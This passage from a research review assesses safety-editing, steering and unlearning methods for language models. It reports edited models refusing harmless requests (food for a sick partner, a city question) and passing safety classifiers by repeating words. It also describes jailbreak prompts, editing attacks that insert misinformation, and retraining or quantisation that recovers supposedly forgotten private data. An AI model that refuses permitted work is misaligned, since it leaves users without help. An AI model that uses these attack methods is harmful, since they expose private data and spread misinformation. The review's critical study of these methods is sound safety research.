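The instruction alone gives about half of the headline gain on each model. On new questions with new attacks, which are closest to what a deployed model would face, it does better than the edit alone. Removing the instruction from the full method cuts Mistral's score on these questions from 93.59 to 60.60. The instruction and the edit together do much better than either one alone, but an operator who wanted a safer model could get a good part of this improvement by adding one sentence, without changing the weights.

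The term L_c seems to matter little. Without it, Mistral's question-answering score fell from 47.53 to 46.05, while LLaMA2's actually rose slightly.

The choice of layer had a larger effect. When the researchers edited a "random" layer of Mistral, average defence over all five kinds of request fell from 96.55 to 67.88, which they take as support for locating the toxic region before editing it. But that figure comes from editing layer 1, and it is lower than the 71.64 that the instruction achieves without any edit. Editing layer 15 gave 76.73, and editing layer 31 gave 77.57. On LLaMA2 the drop was smaller, from 88.59 to 80.26.

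These results show that Mistral's last layer, layer 32, is a good place to edit. They are weaker evidence for the search procedure, because it chose layer 32 for all 1,350 test entries, and always editing the last layer would have worked just as well. The search may have chosen that layer because the hidden state is a running sum, so differences between two texts can build up with depth. As with factual edits, a good layer to edit is not necessarily where the model stores the behaviour.

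Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM generalises because it makes the toxic weights themselves less toxic, whereas SFT and DPO leave those weights as they are and steer activity around them. To test this, they trained a probe on a dataset of toxic comments and used it to score the weights. The toxicity of the edited region fell by 2.72% with DINM and hardly changed with SFT or DPO. The activity flowing into the region shifted under SFT and DPO but not at all under DINM.

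DINM produces no shift because it changes one matrix and nothing before it, so the same text must produce the same input to that matrix. The remaining explanation for a rise in defence of nearly 50 points is the 2.72% change, which is small. The probe may also be measuring the wrong thing, since a polite explanation of how to commit fraud doesn't resemble a toxic comment. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical.

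### Repetition and refusal

DINM had side effects in the original results. Mistral's fluency score fell from 5.34 to 4.58 and LLaMA2's from 6.66 to 5.28, and the edited models often repeated the same refusal sentence. They also refused harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model would typically apologise and say it had no opinions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but describe the overall damage as relatively minor.

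Two later studies found much worse damage. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a measure called defence locality, which compares the original and edited models' answers to harmless requests. A score of 100 would mean that the answers kept the same meaning. DINM scored 66.16 on a chat version of Mistral, 13.55 on LLaMA2 and 3.92 on LLaMA3. In one example, the edited model refused to suggest food for a user's sick girlfriend. The original tests of question answering and summarisation had largely missed this problem. Such refusals also cast doubt on the finding that an edit in one category protects against all nine, because a model that refuses nearly everything would do well on that test too.

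An edited model can pass a safety classifier by repeating one word many times, because such a reply contains nothing harmful. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this "pseudo-detoxification" in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. In their tests, LLaMA3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing but repetition after DINM edits, and only Qwen2-7B stayed both safe and fluent.

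That comparison is unfair to DINM on Mistral because it used a learning rate fifty times the original paper's. But Dong and colleagues also tried a range of rates, including the original. On Mistral, low rates left many unsafe responses, while high rates removed them but caused the repetition.

They also applied ten DINM edits in a row to each model, counting both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. Failures fell steadily only on LLaMA2. On Ministral, edits against different attacks interfered with one another, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. In tests across nine languages, DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2-7B. This is a serious weakness for a safety method because an attacker can translate a request.

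### Checking the request first

Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, leaves the original matrix in place and edits a copy. A simple classifier reads the hidden state at the last token of the request. The model uses the edited copy if the classifier detects a harmful request, and the original otherwise. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

ToxEdit scored about 98% for defence generalisation on all three models. Its defence locality was 98.02 on LLaMA2 and 95.36 on LLaMA3. When the researchers removed the classifier and used the edited copy for every request, defence on LLaMA3 hardly changed, but locality fell to 6.71.

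The classifier, rather than the edit, therefore protects ordinary answers. A system that can recognise a harmful request could return a fixed refusal, so the purpose of the edit is unclear. The results also depend on the classifier's training data. When it was trained on 1,000 prompts from other sources, defence stayed near 100% but locality was only about 65. The researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and ToxEdit still sometimes produces repetitive text.

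### From editing weights to steering

In 2025 Deng and several of her co-authors turned to steering. The basic method takes the hidden states for safe and unsafe responses, subtracts one from the other to get a vector v, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state of each new request:

h′ = h + λv

An operator can switch this off or adjust its strength by changing λ. But v may also carry features unrelated to safety. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these with a method called Steering Target Atoms (STA). Deng is the fourth of the seven authors. STA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any one time. STA keeps only the features that are both stronger and more often active in safe responses than in unsafe ones.

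For example, suppose the thresholds are 1.0 for the difference in strength and 0.3 for the difference in frequency. STA keeps a feature with differences of 2.0 and 0.6 but removes one with differences of 1.5 and 0.05, because a few unusual examples probably account for the second feature's strength. STA then turns the remaining features back into a vector and adds it to the hidden state.

The table gives average defence on SafeEdit and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. It also gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

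| Method | Gemma-2-9B chat, defence | Gemma-2-9B chat, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, defence | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 83.89 | 75.66 | 59.08 | 43.97 |
| Hand-written safety prompt | 88.58 | 74.83 | 60.50 | 46.78 |
| Basic steering | 95.12 | 75.21 | 70.74 | 44.35 |
| STA | 97.56 | 71.65 | 72.23 | 39.35 |

STA gives the best defence on both models, but most of the gain comes from steering of any kind. STA's extra step, removing unrelated features, lowers mathematics performance on both models by more than it improves defence. The step was meant to reduce side effects, but on this test it increased them.

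Wang and colleagues also converted safety prompts into steering vectors, which protected the model better than the prompts themselves. The steered model paid more attention to the harmful question inside an attack, which may explain the improvement. Earlier research suggests that attack prompts work partly by drawing attention away from the question.

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with Deng as last author, introduces AutoSteer, which extends the approach to models that accept images as well as text. Like ToxEdit, AutoSteer intervenes only when it detects a risk. It first uses a score to find the layer that best separates safe from unsafe inputs. A small classifier at that layer then estimates the probability of a toxic output, and a "refusal head" steers the model towards refusing if the risk is high. The paper reports far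 fewer successful attacks through text, images and combinations of the two, with general abilities intact.

In an outside test, *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) found that lowering the threshold for intervening let fewer attacks through but also made the model less useful. The researchers chose 0.5 as a reasonable balance.

### Control and usefulness

DINM, steering and ordinary fine-tuning all seem to lose usefulness as they gain control. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, argue that they share one cause. Deng is the ninth of the twelve authors. They write the output of a layer after any such intervention as

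h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Weight editing changes W and sometimes b, whereas steering changes only b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength.

To measure the effects, they use two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the target behaviour (with probability p) and one that shows its opposite (probability n). "Preference" is log(p/n). "Utility" is log((p + n)/(1 − p − n)), which is high when the model is likely to give one of these two sensible answers. Suppose an intervention changes p from 0.3 to 0.09 and n from 0.1 to 0.01. Preference doubles from 1.10 to 2.20, but utility falls from −0.41 to −2.20 because the model now gives some other answer 90% of the time. DINM's repeated refusals fit this pattern of higher preference and lower utility.

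Across two models and several kinds of intervention, preference rose in proportion to the strength of the intervention and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no intervention and fell as the strength increased in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push hidden states out of the region that the model learned to handle in training. Their equations fit the measurements closely, mostly with R² above 0.95. But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a close fit is only weak evidence for this explanation. Xu and colleagues note that they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

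Control also weakens as instructions become more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), with Deng as corresponding author, introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that measures this with targets at three levels of specificity. For autonomy, a personality trait, the broad target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrow one is to include the term "self-authored". The scores below are for personality on Gemma-2-9B. They run from 0 to 4 and combine success at the target with fluency and following the user's request.

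| Method | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Steering with an average difference | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering works as well as prompting on the broad target, but on the narrow one, the average-difference vector has no effect and the trained vector does much worse than a prompt. Prompting also did better overall on all three models in the study. Sparse autoencoders may not make steering as effective as prompting, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found them much better for steering than earlier work had reported but still worse than prompting on AxBench, another benchmark.

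This seems to conflict with the finding that steering defends better than a safety prompt. One difference is that SteerEval has no attacker, while SafeEdit's inputs include text designed to defeat the safety prompt. Refusing harmful requests is also a broad goal, and steering handles broad goals well. It might poorly enforce a much narrower policy, such as one that allows general information about a drug but forbids doses. This is a guess, because SteerEval does not cover safety-critical subjects.

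### Using editing to insert harm

The same techniques can make a model less safe. In steering, reversing the sign of the multiplier pushes the model away from the target behaviour, and an editing method will insert a false or harmful answer as easily as a good one. Yao and colleagues warned in the ethics note to their 2023 comparison that malicious editing could make a model produce harmful output. In 2024 Canyu Chen and colleagues demonstrated "editing attacks" that inserted misinformation and bias into language models. The risk is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can edit a copy and pass it on.

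## Can a model be made to forget private information and still write well?

A model can learn to withhold private details and still write fluently. Deng's group showed this in *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), testing a method of the same name on private details about invented people. Deng is the fifth of the paper's ten authors. The tests do not establish whether the details are gone from the model's weights.

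Unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if its developer had retrained it without the forget set, the data it should lose. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that both aim for this result and measure how close they come to it. Developers can rarely afford to retrain a model. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model, usually in a few hours.

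### Pushing the answer down

Ordinary training raises the probability of each answer in the data. Gradient ascent (GA) does the reverse. For each question x and answer y in the forget set, it minimises

L(GA) = average of log π(y | x)

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. This loss has no lower limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after the answer has become unlikely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. As Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set it out, its loss is

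L(NPO) = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)))

where π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the sigmoid function (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and β is a setting. Differentiating shows that NPO takes the same step as GA, multiplied by 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 once the answer is a ninth as likely as it was.

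Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. Suppose that the next word of a private address has a probability of 0.90, and that two other words have 0.06 and 0.04. If training cuts the first to 0.01 and the other two keep their proportions, they rise to 0.594 and 0.396. The word that is now most likely may be another private detail or make no sense. If training then cuts that word to 0.01 too, the third word rises to 0.98. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the probability can end up on almost anything, and each bad word makes the next one harder to predict. Xu and colleagues call this the "probability seesaw effect".

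A very low probability is also the wrong target. Lu and colleagues retrained a model without the forget set and found that the probabilities it gave to the forgotten answers varied widely, because the remaining data made some of them predictable. When asked about a book by a fictitious author, the retrained model produced a plausible title, while a collapsed model produced "keen keen keen". The gibberish had the lower log probability under the original model (−1.50 against −1.00), so a method that minimises this quantity would rank the gibberish above the plausible title.

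### Training on vague answers

ReLearn gives the model something else to write. It works in five steps:

1. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites each question in the forget set in four ways. It rephrases the question, adds context, adds typing errors or changes the logic.
2. It writes a vague but relevant answer to each new question.
3. It checks the answers for private details and rewrites any that fail. Its instructions treat birth dates and awards as public, but parents' names and home addresses as private.
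4. The researchers also split each answer into the start of a sentence and its completion, and add an equal amount of general question-and-answer data.
5. They fine-tune the original model on all of this and on the retain set, the data it should keep.

The loss has three parts:

L = L(GDF) + L(GDR) + L(KLR)

L(GDF) falls as the vague answers and the general answers become more probable. L(GDR) falls as the correct answers in the retain set become more probable. L(KLR) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model. Preparing the data cost about $0.42 per dataset, and the whole process took four hours on one of them.

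One test question is how fans can contact Priya Gupta, a fictional writer. The original model gives her email and street address. After GA or NPO, it repeats the word "at". After ReLearn, it replies that fans "may explore established communication channels". This protects her privacy, but the model was trained to give this kind of reply. A model that had never seen her data might reply that it has no information about her, or invent an address.

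### How to score forgetting

Researchers often score unlearning with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. It counts every word equally, so an answer can score low and still contain the email address. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text. The repeated "at" had a perplexity of 1.22, which counts as better than the 7.43 for the original model's good answer.

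Xu and colleagues propose three replacements. Two of them use a separate model to detect contradictions, along with E, the share of the reference answer's key details that appear in the model's answer.

- **Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR)** is the share of answers where E is below 0.3 or the answer contradicts the reference.
- **Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR)** is the share of answers where E is above 0.3 and there is no contradiction.
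- **Linguistic Score (LS)** combines perplexity (PPL) with two measures of vocabulary, Brunet's index (BI) and Honoré's statistic (HS).

KFR has a serious flaw as a measure of privacy. If the reference contains four key details and the model reveals only the email address, E is 0.25 and the answer counts as forgotten.

For a single answer, the published definition of LS simplifies to

LS = 3 / (3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS)

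Brunet's index is 128 for the repeated "at" and 8.34 for the original answer, so the original answer correctly scores higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.02. Honoré's statistic (HS) is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so 1/HS barely affects the score. ReLearn's reply about Priya Gupta scores only 0.05 because its roundabout wording has a perplexity of 46.74.

### Results on two sets of invented people

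Xu and colleagues used two datasets. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of them. KnowUnDo has questions that GPT-4 wrote about sensitive content, and its test questions differ from the ones used for unlearning. The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers about the forgotten material from 1 to 5.

| Method | KnowUnDo KFR | KnowUnDo KRR | KnowUnDo fluency | TOFU KFR | TOFU KRR | TOFU fluency |
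|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| GA + retain-set training | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| NPO + divergence penalty | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 3.76 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 |

A model trained with ReLearn forgets less than one trained with the strongest NPO baseline, but it retains far more of its other knowledge and writes much better. Three volunteers who rated answers without knowing which method produced them agreed, giving ReLearn 4.30 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency, compared with 4.82, 1.22 and 1.18 for NPO. MMLU exam scores hardly changed under any method, so they would not have revealed the collapse in writing quality.

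The comparison favours ReLearn because its loss includes both retain-set training and the divergence penalty, whereas each baseline had only one of them, and no baseline had the extra general data. Some of ReLearn's advantage in retention could come from these additions rather than from the vague answers. The advantage was also much smaller on Gemma-2-2b, where ReLearn scored 0.86 for forgetting and 0.66 for retention, compared with 0.94 and 0.59 for NPO with retain-set training. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare any of these models with one retrained without the forget set, although TOFU was designed for that comparison.

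### Has the information gone?

A model that has learned to answer vaguely may still hold the private information in its weights. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) lists ReLearn among methods that hide knowledge by adding new associations on top of it. The same worry applies to KnowEdit's erasure task, which replaced private details with "I don't know".

Sun and colleagues tested NPO and WHP+, but not ReLearn. WHP+ trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. On multiple-choice questions with five options, accuracy about the targets fell from 74.26% to 36.73% after WHP+, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, accuracy rose to 71.79%. Their yes-or-no questions are less informative, because the WHP+ model answered yes to every question about the targets, regardless of the correct answer.

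Three of ReLearn's own tests bear on the objection. In the first, the researchers converted the weights to a number format with fewer significant digits. KFR fell by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO but rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. One GA model that had been repeating "at" gave a man's street address after the conversion, so the address had clearly remained in the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports a similar weakness in NPO. Compressing the weights to four bits raised NPO's score for remembered knowledge from 2.10 to 30.30 on MUSE, a benchmark of copyrighted text, but made almost no difference on questions about hazardous knowledge.

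The second test used a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. KFR fell by 5.0% for GA and 9.1% for NPO but rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. The NPO model gave out Priya Gupta's email address, while the ReLearn model mentioned only an "official email channel".

For the third, Xu and colleagues looked at which words each layer favours as the model completes "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is". In the original model, "address" and part of the answer both appear. After ReLearn, the later layers still favour related words such as "located", but not the answer. After NPO, "address" appears before layer 20 and then gives way to "at". The ReLearn model also had weaker connections from the names of sensitive entities. This is decent evidence that the ReLearn model no longer retrieves the address when asked in the usual way. But a few prompts can't settle whether the fact is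 gone from the weights, or whether DINM makes weights less toxic. All three parts of ReLearn's loss concern outputs, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the general point that training a model's outputs does not guarantee that its hidden states stop encoding the sensitive content.

### Bringing it back with more training

Xu and colleagues did not try further fine-tuning, which is a harder test, and there seems to be no published study that retrains a ReLearn model. The tests they did run are a poor substitute. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model unlearned with a GA-based method that recovered the knowledge after retraining, but not under lower precision, reworded prompts or a jailbreak.

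The most detailed evidence on other methods comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. They used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero. Retraining raised it to 68.42% for GA and 18.33% for NPO. Guessing would give about 33%, since each question had three options, so GA had clearly left knowledge in the model. NPO's score was below chance and so is not evidence that knowledge remained.

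They also report that harmless training brings facts back. After 1,000 ordinary instructions, however, no method on the Llama model scored above the 33.33% expected from guessing. The clearest recovery was with GA on a Qwen model, which scored 63.64%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content from harmless data, and attributes this to similar syntax.

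DPO's result is the most relevant to ReLearn because both methods train the model towards a replacement answer. On TOFU, retraining the DPO model on a tenth of the forget set raised its ROUGE-L score on the remaining questions from 19.57 to 87.39, close to the original 90.42. Some of this gain may have come from relearning the style of the answers, but Yang and colleagues' own method reached only 31.82 after the same retraining, so most of DPO's recovery was probably hidden knowledge. DPO did better on the celebrity questions, at 31.58%, so these results are a reason to test ReLearn but not enough to predict that it would fail.

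Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why forgotten answers can return after later training. They multiplied each neuron's activity by its effect on the probability of the forgotten answer, which shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that probability. After unlearning, the neurons that had raised it mostly still did, while others had begun to lower it. Later training can disturb the second group, so that the model gives the answer again. Their method penalises this new suppression, so that unlearning has to weaken the original support for the answer.

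Retraining tests need a control, since any model can learn a fact it is taught. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that access to the forgotten examples is what makes an attack strong, and that indirect substitutes recover far less. A suitable control is a model that never saw those examples. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) uses such a model as its standard for judging unlearning methods. A broken model can also pass a retraining test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. *DETER* (2026) reports better resistance from suppressing a subject during the original training, but this doesn't help someone who asks for deletion afterwards.

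### Merging two flawed models

The group met the same measurement problem in SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition on removing sensitive content. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes their entry, which came second of 26 teams. Deng is the seventh of the paper's nine authors. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model using NPO with both retention terms used in ReLearn. One version forgot too much and the other too little, so they merged the two.

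The merging method, TIES, drops the smallest weight changes. When the two versions' remaining changes to a weight go in opposite directions, it keeps the larger one. If one version raised a weight by 0.6 and the other lowered it by 0.2, the merged model raises it by 0.6. When the changes go in the same direction, TIES averages them, so increases of 0.4 and 0.2 become an increase of 0.3.

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. A score near 0 is as revealing as one near 1, since the attacker can reverse the guess. In the team's own tests, the two versions scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501. The merged model did much worse on the organisers' hidden data, where it got 0.048 out of 1 for resisting this attack, about the same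 as the over-forgetting version had in the team's own tests (0.045). The team suggests that differences between the datasets may be responsible.

The merged model had a near-perfect score, but it answered "6 6 6" both when asked for a person's email address and when asked which city has the Eiffel Tower. On 50 common-knowledge questions, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original model. The team concluded that ROUGE and membership scores are not enough to show that unlearning succeeded. A long answer can leak an address and still get a low ROUGE score, and a broken model can get a good membership score.

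They also argue that researchers should not overload unlearning with goals such as resistance to retraining. That is reasonable if users can reach the model only through its developer's service and can't fine-tune it there. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so the argument is harder to reconcile with the appendix to *ReLearn*, which calls for complete suppression of personal information "even under attack".
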